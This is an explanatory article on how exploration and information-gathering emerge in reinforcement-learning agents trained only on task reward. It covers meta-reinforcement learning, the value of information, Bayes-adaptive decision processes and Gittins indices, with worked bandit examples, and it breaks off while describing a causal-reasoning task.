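# Exploration and information gathering that emerge from task reward alone

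## What does it mean for exploration to emerge without being rewarded?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Exploration is the part of this learning in which the program acts to gain information, giving up some immediate score or time to do so. Designers usually build exploration in, often by adding extra score for novelty or surprise. But some programs learn to experiment and gather information even though their designers score them only on completing tasks. Researchers call this exploration emergent. The term can refer to quite different things, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

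### Agents, rewards and hidden information

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. As Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

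$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return. Discounting matters for exploration because an agent gives up reward while it gathers information and benefits from that information later.

Often the agent cannot observe everything relevant to its choice. A standard example is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose payout rates the agent does not know. Suppose one arm has paid out six times in ten pulls and another once in two. The first looks better, but two pulls are little evidence about the second, and an agent that always pulls the first will never learn more about the second. Using what one already knows is called *exploitation*. Amin and colleagues explain that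 an agent that sees only a small part of its environment ends up with a poor policy, while one that keeps investigating forgoes reward.

The simplest way to force exploration is randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Designers can also make the agent optimistic about options, or arms, that it has hardly tried. The UCB1 rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus $c\sqrt{2\log t/T_i}$, where $t$ counts all pulls, $T_i$ counts pulls of that arm and $c$ is a constant, so a neglected arm's score rises until the agent tries it. Another method is to add an *intrinsic bonus*, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or information gained, whether or not they help with the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the total reward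 as $r = r^e + \eta_t r^i$, where $r^e$ is the *task reward* (the reward for doing the task and nothing else), $r^i$ is the bonus, and $\eta_t$ is a weight that designers can shrink over time. A popular bonus is prediction error, where the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next and gets more reward where the model is wrong. The bonus changes the problem that the agent is solving, and if it never fades, the final policy can be worse at the task than the best available one.

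### Learning how to learn

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains one agent with memory on many different tasks, so that it learns how to learn a new one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef. Pots and spices are in different places in each kitchen, so a fixed routine won't work. A robot trained in many kitchens can learn to open all the cupboards when it arrives in a new one, and to remember what was in them.

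The agent learns through two processes. In the slow *outer loop*, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions) over a great many tasks. In the fast *inner loop*, the agent uses its memory to adapt to one particular task, without needing to change its weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built such an agent from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the current state of the environment, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of a run. The internal state carries over between runs and resets only when the task changes. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, took the same approach and found that the network still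 learned new tasks after they froze its weights. When they withheld the reward from its inputs, it performed at chance.

One run at a task, from its starting state to its end, is an *attempt*. A series of attempts at the same task, during which the agent keeps its memory, is a *block*. If a block consists of $H$ attempts of $T$ steps each, the outer loop in RL² maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

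which is the expected discounted reward over the whole block, averaged over the tasks that the agent might face. The sum contains no term for information. It does contain the later attempts, though, and those can go better if the agent has learned something in the earlier ones. As Beck and colleagues point out, the identity of the task is itself a piece of hidden information, so a block is in effect one long problem in which the agent cannot see which task it is in and has to infer it from what happens.

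Researchers have not agreed on terms for attempts and blocks. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) calls a series a "block" and a single run an "episode". A footnote in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) notes that the paper reverses the usage of Duan and colleagues.

| | Attempt | Block |
|---|---|---|
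| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial, or lifetime |
| Rentschler and Roberts | episode | block |
| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode |
| Wang and colleagues, bandit tasks | trial (a single pull) | episode |

### Exploration during training and exploration after it

Exploration can happen in either loop. *Training-time exploration*, in the outer loop, is the variation in behaviour that lets the training process find better policies. *Learned exploration*, in the inner loop, is what the trained agent does in a new task with its weights fixed. For the robot chef, training-time exploration first gets the untrained robot to open a cupboard, and learned exploration is the trained robot's search of a kitchen it has never seen. Beck and colleagues call outer-loop exploration "meta-exploration" and acknowledge that the two kinds can be hard to distinguish,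 since both loops use the same data.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) claims that exploration can emerge during training. Its agent has a single goal state to reach and gets no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals, yet it develops directed exploration. In another experiment, where the goal was impossible to reach, the agent explored much of the maze but missed a fair number of states.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a goal-conditioned agent explores without an explicit exploration bonus. The agent learns an internal representation of each state and heads for states whose representation resembles that of the goal. Training lowers the resemblance for states along failed paths, which sends the agent elsewhere. Once the agent has found the goal, training raises the resemblance along the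 path that led there, and exploration gives way to exploitation. The same dynamics appeared in a simplified version that used tables in place of neural networks. The objective implicitly rewards the agent for being in states that resemble the goal, which works rather like an exploration bonus. This finding concerns an agent still learning one task, and it leaves open whether a finished agent would investigate an unfamiliar one.

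Rentschler and Roberts provide the opposite case, in which all the training data came from uniformly random actions. The experimenters therefore supplied all the exploration during training. They trained a language model on these data to estimate the value of each action, using only task rewards. They then filled its memory with a stretch of random play and tested it on new bandits and small mazes. On three-armed bandits it scored 0.70, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an all-knowing player scores 1. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one guess at every arm's payout from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess, scored 0.61. An agent can therefore explore at test time without being rewarded for exploring, even when its training data came from random actions.

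### What evidence of emergence needs

The first condition is that the reward contains no exploration bonus, either in training or in testing. Training matters because an agent that earned bonuses while it was learning will keep exploring after they stop. This condition rules out many successful systems, including a family of methods described by Beck and colleagues that reward the agent during training for gathering information that helps identify the task.

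The agent must also give up immediate reward or time to get the information. Otherwise, the information may be a by-product of seeking reward in the ordinary way. Some experiments remove this sacrifice by leaving the first few attempts of each block out of the score. Exploring in those attempts is always optimal because the agent has no reward to lose. An agent may well learn to explore from task reward under this scheme, but its behaviour in the unscored attempts doesn't show whether it would sacrifice reward for information.

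Finally, the agent's later choices must depend on what it found. An agent that looks into every cupboard and then cooks the same meal it would have cooked anyway has not gathered information in the sense meant here. High total reward is partial evidence that the agent used what it found. Rentschler and Roberts treat total reward as the best measure of exploration, but a high score is not direct evidence that the agent passed up any reward to achieve it.

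One of the bandit experiments of Wang and colleagues meets all these conditions. In each block of five pulls, the network chose among eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and a target arm gave 5, and the target changed at random from block to block. The eleventh arm gave only between 0.1 and 1, but the amount identified the target, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target. On the first pull, this informative arm had an expected reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other arm. The trained network pulled it once and then pulled the target for the rest of the block. It gave up 0.85 in expected reward on the first pull, and because the target moved at random, it could have chosen the right arm every time only by using the information from that pull.

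The result is limited because the informative arm was the same one in every block. The network had learned during training which arm to consult and did not have to discover this within a block. Training also forced some exploration through an entropy term, which favours unpredictable choices and which the researchers reduced to zero as training went on. That term helps explain how training came across the informative arm, but it favours all the arms equally, so it cannot explain why the finished network preferred that one. The experiment also does not settle whether the network sought the information only as a means to reward.

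### Why variety and coverage are not enough

Random variation turns up information by accident, and it sacrifices as much reward when there is nothing to learn as when there is a lot. Thompson sampling, which varies its choices fairly intelligently, did worse than the trained network on the eleven-armed task even when Wang and colleagues gave it the true odds. It tried one candidate arm after another until it hit the target. It never pulled the informative arm, because that arm doesn't give the highest reward in any version of the task.

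Psychologists have had to make the same distinction in people, between choosing an option to learn about it and choosing more randomly. In the Horizon Task, participants choose between two options with unknown payouts, and they have either one choice or six. With one choice left, they can't use anything they learn, so the one-choice games serve as a baseline. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this baseline controls for ordinary randomness and for liking or disliking ambiguity in itself. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that both kinds of exploration increase when six choices remain, with people picking the less familiar option more often and choosing less predictably. Greater variability can thus be a response to having more choices left, but only the shift towards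 the less familiar option shows that people are choosing something for what it reveals.

A result from Rentschler and Roberts shows how easily varied choices can be mistaken for deliberate information gathering. They trained one bandit agent to maximise only the reward of the current pull. It still varied its choices at first and settled down as it gained experience. Later pulls counted for nothing in its objective, so it is very unlikely to have been giving up reward early on to gain information. The researchers suspect that the network was doing something close to Thompson sampling.

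Wide coverage is weak evidence too. Rentschler and Roberts counted how often the agent visited each square in one of their mazes, a small grid with holes in it. Over the first three attempts, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square next to it, and it spread out later. Its visits to the holes are more informative, falling from about 9% of its steps early on to 0.2% from the eighth attempt onwards. The grid did not change between attempts, and the agent was using what it had learned about it.

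Seeking coverage can even lead an agent away from information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Playing keeps the display producing digits and colours by a random rule the agent already knows, so the agent sees far more variety but learns nothing from it. Viteri and colleagues proved that a bonus for rarely seen observations makes playing the best policy in any run of 64 steps or more, and that a bonus for surprising observations does so at every discount factor. In a separate example with three states, a reward for spreading visits widely leads the agent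 to skip the one action that would settle the unknown fact. These proofs show which policies maximise each bonus, not which policies an agent would find in training. A bonus for information gained does favour inspection in any finite run, but it would be just as large if none of the agent's tasks involved the alarm.

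## Why would an agent that seeks only reward pay for information?

Information can raise an agent's later reward by more than the reward the agent gives up to get it. A two-armed bandit shows when this happens. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B either always gives 1, with probability 0.4, or always gives 0. The agent knows all of this except which kind of arm B it faces, and a single pull of B would reveal that.

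B's first pull pays 0.4 on average, so testing B costs 0.2 compared with pulling A. If B turns out to be the good kind, every later pull earns 1 instead of 0.6. If it turns out to be the bad kind, the agent goes back to A and loses nothing more. Each pull after the test is therefore worth an extra 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on average. Over $T$ pulls, staying with A yields $0.6T$, and testing B first yields

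$$0.4T + 0.6 \times 0.6\,(T-1) = 0.76T - 0.36$$

| Pulls | Stay with A | Test B first | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 | 1.24 |

The agent can recover the 0.2 if it has three pulls but not if it has two, because then only one pull remains after the test. An agent that is going to test should do so on its first pull, since each pull of A beforehand leaves one fewer in which to use the result.

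These are averages. With ten pulls, testing leaves the agent worse off 60% of the time, when B is the bad kind and the agent collects 5.4 instead of 6. Testing is still the better policy because the agent collects 10 the other 40% of the time.

The *value of information* is the gain in expected reward from learning something before making later choices. Here it is 0.16 for each pull after the test, and the agent should test when the total over those pulls exceeds 0.2. The calculation includes no separate reward for knowing what B is.

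### When information is free

Decision theorists first worked out the simpler case in which information is free. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based only on the fact that the champion jockey will be riding. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note with a proof that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses.

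Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. The agent must choose one of several acts $A_j$ and doesn't know which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of a free experiment. An agent that chooses at once has to pick one act for all cases, so the best it can expect is

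$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The sum over results makes no difference to this number, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each hypothesis. It is there for the comparison. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and the maximum moves inside the sum:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This can't be smaller than the other expression, because the agent that looks can pick the same act whatever it sees. The two are equal when a single act is best for every possible result.

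If an agent with one pull left on the two-armed bandit can learn for free which kind of arm B is, its expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. If there is also an arm C that gives a reward of either 0.1 or 0.5, learning which has no value over any number of pulls, because A is better either way. Information that can't change a later choice has no value to an agent that seeks only reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about exploration: optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns and ignores distracting parts of the environment.

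Others reached the result before Good. Torsell credits earlier arguments to the logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931, and to the statistician L. J. Savage, in 1954. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved it in the 1920s, in a note that went unpublished for decades. The note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), treats the best expected payoff an agent can get as a function of how probable it thinks some proposition is, and shows that this curve bends upwards. Evidence moves the agent's probability up or down, and because the curve bends upwards, the average payoff at the two possible new probabilities is greater than the payoff at the original one.

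Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust its actions by small degrees, which makes the curve bend everywhere and gives any relevant evidence some value. With two arms and one pull left, the curve stays flat at 0.6 until the probability that B is good reaches 0.6, then rises. A hint that moved the agent's probability from 0.4 to either 0.3 or 0.5 would be relevant to B but worth nothing, because the agent would pull A in both cases.

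### Putting a price on information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, turned the idea into a method for pricing information. His 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), begins by separating the value of information from its amount. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information depends only on probabilities. If losing all your assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either is equally informative by this measure. In the two-armed bandit, learning which kind of arm B is provides about 0.97 bits, whether the agent has no pulls left or ten, but the value of learning it is 0 with no pulls left and 1.6 with ten. An intrinsic bonus for information gained depends on the number of bits, so it would be the same in both cases.

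Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2 (all values equally likely). Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then supposed that a clairvoyant offers to reveal one or both of the unknowns and calculated how much each answer would add to expected profit:

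- the company's own cost: 1/96
- the lowest rival bid: 27/96
- both together: 29/96

The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that the company can do more with the bid, because knowing it lets the company win the contract whenever it likes by bidding just below. Knowing both the bid and the cost is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so one cannot always value each piece of information separately.

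A clairvoyant's answer is worth at least as much as any real experiment on the same question, so its value is the most an agent should give up to run one. For arm B this bound is $0.16T$, or 1.6 with ten pulls. Testing B gains 1.24, and the agent loses the other 0.36 because it has to find out for itself.

### What Good's theorem assumes

Among the assumptions behind Good's proof that Skyrms lists in *The Value of Knowledge* is that making the observation doesn't change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, so it is already used up when he needs it.

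The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly on the evidence and then choose the best act given those beliefs. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act. Neither has reason to want the evidence. The same assumption matters for simple learning agents, because one without memory cannot update on anything it saw earlier.

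The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its acts. It fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how well the agent would expect things to go on learning that it had performed them. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if she expected the player to take it alone. Suppose the player may look inside first. If he looks, he will take the $1,000 as well, whatever he sees, and players who do that have usually found the box empty. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so a player who follows evidential decision theory declines to look.

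Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and then examines the proof's assumptions. The algebra is sound, so any counterexample has to violate one of those assumptions. An ordinary bandit violates only the assumption that the agent can gather evidence without giving up any reward.

### Making belief part of the state

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually gets its evidence by acting, and the same action affects both what it earns and what it learns. Feldbaum (1960), in the control engineering paper *Dual control theory. I*, introduced *dual control*, in which a controller's signals both steer a system and probe it, and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal controller. Pulling arm B is dual in this sense because it collects a payout and reveals what later payouts will be.

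The modern formulation of the problem is the *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, which Amin and colleagues credit to Michael Duff's 2002 work. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each task it might be facing, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. The current set of probabilities is its *belief*, $b$. This formulation treats the belief as part of the state, so the agent is in a *hyperstate* $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the environment's ordinary state. Each action can change both parts.

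Let $V^*(s,b)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from this hyperstate. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_m b(m)\,R_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,r} P(s', r \mid s, b, a)\; V^*(s', b') \right]$$

The agent assigns probability $b(m)$ to each possible task $m$. $R_m(s,a)$ is the expected task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $m$ is the true task, so the first sum is the agent's expected immediate reward. $P(s', r \mid s, b, a)$ is the probability, given the agent's belief, that the next state will be $s'$ and the reward $r$. After seeing $s'$ and $r$, the agent updates $b$ to $b'$ using Bayes' rule. The discount factor is $\gamma$.

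The equation has no exploration term, only task reward received now or later. Information affects an action's value only through $b'$. Some actions lead to beliefs from which the agent can earn more reward, and the value of those actions includes that future reward. A policy that solves the equation is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return given the same prior.

The best action normally depends on everything the agent has seen so far. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) explains that adding the agent's belief to the state gives a hyperstate containing all of the history that matters, so one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) concludes that standard reinforcement-learning techniques can then solve the exploration problem.

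For the two-armed bandit, the belief is a single number, the probability that B is good. It starts at 0.4 and jumps to 1 or 0 after a test. Write $V_n(b)$ for the best expected total with $n$ pulls left, without discounting. With one pull left, $V_1(1) = 1$ and $V_1(0.4) = V_1(0) = 0.6$. With two left and a belief of 0.4, the choices are

- pull A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- pull B: 0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 1.16

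so $V_2(0.4) = 1.2$, and the agent pulls A. With three left, they are

- pull A: 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8
- pull B: 0.4 + (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.2) = 1.92

and the agent pulls B. It switches to testing simply because there is now more reward left to collect.

If the agent has no memory, its belief stays at 0.4. Each pull of B is then worth 0.4 and each pull of A is worth 0.6, so testing B never raises the agent's expected reward, however long it plays.

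The same arithmetic explains why Wang and colleagues' trained network pulled the informative arm first in the eleven-armed task. On average, pulling that arm once and then the target four times earns 20.55, while trying the candidate arms one by one until the target turns up earns 11.

### What Bayes-optimal does and does not promise

A Bayes-optimal agent does worse than one that already knows the task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it typically earns less at first because it has to explore. With ten pulls of the two-armed bandit, an agent that knew B's kind from the start would average 7.6, while the best an uninformed agent can average is 7.24.

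A Bayes-optimal agent does not always find the best option. Suppose the agent's prior gives B only a 0.1 chance of being good. Testing B then lowers expected reward by 0.5 on that pull and raises it by only 0.04 on each later pull, so a test is worthwhile only if there are at least 14 pulls in total. With ten pulls, the optimal agent stays with A and never learns what B is, even when B would have given a reward of 1 every time. Staying with A is the right choice given that prior, though it can look like premature exploitation.

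### Gittins indices

Working backwards through every possible belief soon becomes laborious, but for some bandits there is a shortcut. The statistician John Gittins showed that an agent can score each arm independently of the others, and that always pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal. *Gittins Allocation Indices* describes the score as combining an arm's expected reward with the value of the information the agent would get by pulling it. For arms that either give a reward or don't, the score depends only on how many times the agent has pulled the arm and how many of those pulls gave a reward, and published tables list the scores for certain discount factors.

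One way to define the *Gittins index* is to imagine that the agent must pay a fixed fee for each pull of an arm and may stop for good at any time. The index is the fee at which the agent, stopping at the best moment, would just break even. Arm A's index is 0.6. With arm B the agent would pull once, carry on if the arm paid and stop if it didn't. Setting the expected gain to zero gives

$$(0.4 - \lambda) + 0.4\,\frac{\gamma\,(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.6\gamma}$$

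where $\lambda$ is the fee. If $\gamma$ is 0, so that only the present pull counts, B's index equals its average payout of 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.87, and the difference of 0.47 comes entirely from the option to use what the first pull reveals. B's index passes A's 0.6 when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. With endless discounted pulls, that is the point at which testing B starts to pay.

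The shortcut works only when reward is discounted and pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. The eleven-armed task violates the second condition. An index calculated for the informative arm alone could never exceed 1, that arm's maximum reward, while every other arm starts with an index of at least 1.4, so an agent following the rule would never pull the informative arm. The Bellman equation over beliefs still works for this task because the belief covers all the arms at once.

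### What a bonus changes

Designers can add an intrinsic reward to the same framework, which gives the Bellman equation an exploration term. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats exploration as a complementary task and defines intrinsic rewards as a function of the agent's current belief.

In the two-armed bandit with two pulls, testing B earns 1.16 in task reward, 0.04 less than the 1.2 the agent would get without testing. If the designer adds a bonus of more than 0.04 for finding out what B is, the agent will test and give up that 0.04. With three or more pulls, the bonus doesn't change the choice between A and B, since the agent would have tested anyway. But a bonus large enough to cover the loss would make the agent willing to investigate arm C, which is never worth pulling.

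So a bonus can't help an agent that can solve the equation exactly, and it may hurt. The argument for bonuses is that agents generally can't solve the equation exactly.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which rules out exact solutions for large problems. Simple bandits avoid this growth because many histories lead to the same belief. After 20 pulls of a two-armed bandit where each pull wins or loses, there are about a trillion possible histories. But an agent with independent beliefs about the arms needs only the number of wins and losses on each, and there are 1,771 combinations of those. Few larger problems can be summarized so compactly. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that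 updating the belief and planning with it are both generally intractable, and suggests using meta-learning to approximate the updating. Its own method also adds an exploration bonus.

Training may not find an optimal policy, even when that policy is easy to compute. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used Gittins indices to calculate optimal play on small bandit problems and found that trained networks came very close to it. They note that this result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that converges to it, and that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks.

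Training could go wrong in the two-armed bandit because testing B increases reward only if the agent then acts on the result. Early in training, an agent that hasn't yet learned to do that will earn 0.4 on average from B and 0.6 from A, no matter how many pulls it has, so training on task reward will push it towards A. If it stops trying B altogether, it will get no more results to learn from.

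## How does training across many tasks produce an agent that experiments?

An agent that tests arm B but ignores the result only loses reward by testing. Training therefore has to teach it both to test and to act on the result. Memory-based meta-reinforcement learning does this by giving the agent one unfamiliar task after another and adjusting its weights according to the reward from whole blocks. Duan et al. and Wang et al. each published a version of the method in November 2016.

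### The training procedure

In outline, the training loop is:

```
repeat until training ends:
    task   <- a random draw from the training tasks
    memory <- blank
    for each attempt in the block:
        put the task in its starting state
        for each step of the attempt:
            action, memory <- network(state, last action,
                                      last reward, end flag, memory)
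            state, reward, end flag <- task(action)
    change the weights so that actions followed by
        more reward in the block become more likely
```

In practice, each weight update averages over many blocks. The network's inputs include its last action and reward because it needs both to infer what its actions have revealed.

Because tasks are drawn at random, the agent can't just store the answer in its weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, note that an agent trained to find rewards in one maze learns the solution to that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones. Duan and colleagues state that the agent has to adapt to what it has seen as long as different tasks require different strategies.

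### How an early action gets credit for later reward

Let $J(w)$ be the training objective, the expected reward of a whole block averaged over tasks, for a network with weights $w$. Both teams used policy-gradient methods, which estimate how a small change in each weight would change $J$. In its basic form, and leaving out discounting, the estimate is

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_t)\,\bigl(G_t - V(h_t)\bigr)\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} r_k$$

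Here $\pi_w$ is the network's policy, $N$ is the number of steps in the block, $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed in the block before choosing action $a_t$, $G_t$ is the total reward from that step to the end of the block, and $V(h_t)$ is a running estimate of what $G_t$ usually is after such a history. If $G_t$ exceeds $V(h_t)$, the update makes $a_t$ more likely after similar histories. $G_t$ includes reward from later attempts in the block. If it counted only the current attempt, the update would discourage an action that lowered reward in the first attempt but raised it in the second.

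In the two-armed bandit from the last section, arm A always gives 0.6, while arm B has a 0.4 probability of giving 1 on every pull and otherwise always gives nothing. To keep the example simple, a block lasts ten pulls and the network remembers only the result of its first pull. An untrained network pulls each arm half the time, regardless of earlier results. Its total reward for the block averages 4.9 if it starts with B and 5.1 if it starts with A, so the training update makes it less likely to start with B.

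Training also changes the later pulls. After B has succeeded, pulling it again earns 1, while pulling A earns 0.6. After B has failed, pulling it again earns nothing, while A still earns 0.6. The network can learn to use B's result without foresight because the better choice earns more immediately. Suppose it has learned only slightly, and pulls B 55% of the time after a win, 45% after a loss and still 50% after starting with A. Starting with B now averages 5.13, already more than the 5.1 from starting with A. From then on, the updates favour testing B, and the advantage of testing grows as the network gets better at using the result. Once it uses the result perfectly, testing averages 7.24, against 6 for staying with A.

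So the agent learns to use information before it learns to seek it. Until then, it has to pull B occasionally, or training stalls. The entropy term in Wang and colleagues' training helps keep the agent pulling B.

### Results on bandits and mazes

Duan and colleagues trained RL² on bandits whose arms each paid 1 or 0, with payout rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with several hand-designed methods, and gave the Bayesian ones the true distribution of payout rates. The results below are a selection, and each is the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits. "Greedy" means always pulling the arm with the best average so far.

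| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can beat the Gittins index in short games because the index is optimal for endless play with discounted rewards, and the researchers had to approximate it. The ten-pull games are weak evidence about exploration, since the greedy rule does almost as well as any other method. The 100-pull games are better evidence, because there RL² scores well above the greedy rule and about the same as the Gittins index.

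With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² achieved about 88% of the Gittins index's improvement over random play, and the greedy rule achieved about 72%. To find out why RL² fell short, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player's choices. It then matched the Gittins player on new bandits, so the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

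Duan and colleagues also tested RL² in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where each attempt lasted ten steps. With ten attempts per world, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, and the best hand-designed method, which adds a bonus for rarely visited states and actions, earned 150.2. With 100 attempts, RL² earned 1,913.7, the bonus method earned 1,935.1, and another hand-designed method did best with 1,973.9. They think that RL² did well with ten attempts because it had learned to start exploiting sooner, and that more attempts make the outer loop's problem harder.

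Their largest test used mazes that the agent saw through a first-person camera. The agent got two attempts to reach a hidden target in each maze, with a small penalty for every step. On 1,000 new small mazes, the average length of a successful attempt fell from 52.4 steps on the first to 39.1 on the second, and the second attempt was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of mazes. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied a great deal. Even that agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

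The maze results show that the agent carries information from one attempt to the next. They are weaker evidence that it would give up reward to get information, because finding the target in the first attempt already earns a reward.

Wang and colleagues showed that training produces a strategy suited to the kind of task the network was trained on. On two-armed bandits with unrelated arms, their network did better than Thompson sampling and somewhat worse than the Gittins index. They then linked the arms, so that a high payout rate on one meant a low rate on the other. Networks trained on linked arms did better on them than a network trained on unrelated arms, but worse on unrelated arms. A network that has learned to treat every pull as informative about both arms will explore badly when the arms are unrelated.

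Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task, in which a low-reward arm identifies the best one, is the clearest early case of an agent giving up reward for information. They trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8, which makes later reward count for much less. Consulting the informative arm and then pulling the target still yields about 12.4 in discounted reward, compared with about 6.8 for searching the arms one by one. The first pull gets credit for most of that 12.4, although it yields only 0.55 itself. They also made the clue easy to read by giving the network the last reward as a one-hot code, with a separate input for each possible value.

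Another task adapted Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. In each block of trials, the agent saw two unfamiliar images, and the same one gave a reward every time. Successful networks chose at random on the first trial and correctly from then on, whichever image they had tried first. Only 43% of training runs reached that level, even with the best settings and the better of two network designs.

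### Choosing experiments on a causal system

In these bandits the agent learns something from almost any pull. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task that separates gathering information from earning reward. Each five-step episode used a new system of five variables, some of which raised or lowered others. The agent could observe four of them. On each of the first four steps, it could set a variable to 5 and see how the other visible variables changed. These steps earned no reward. On the fifth step, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then chose a variable and received that variable's value as its reward.

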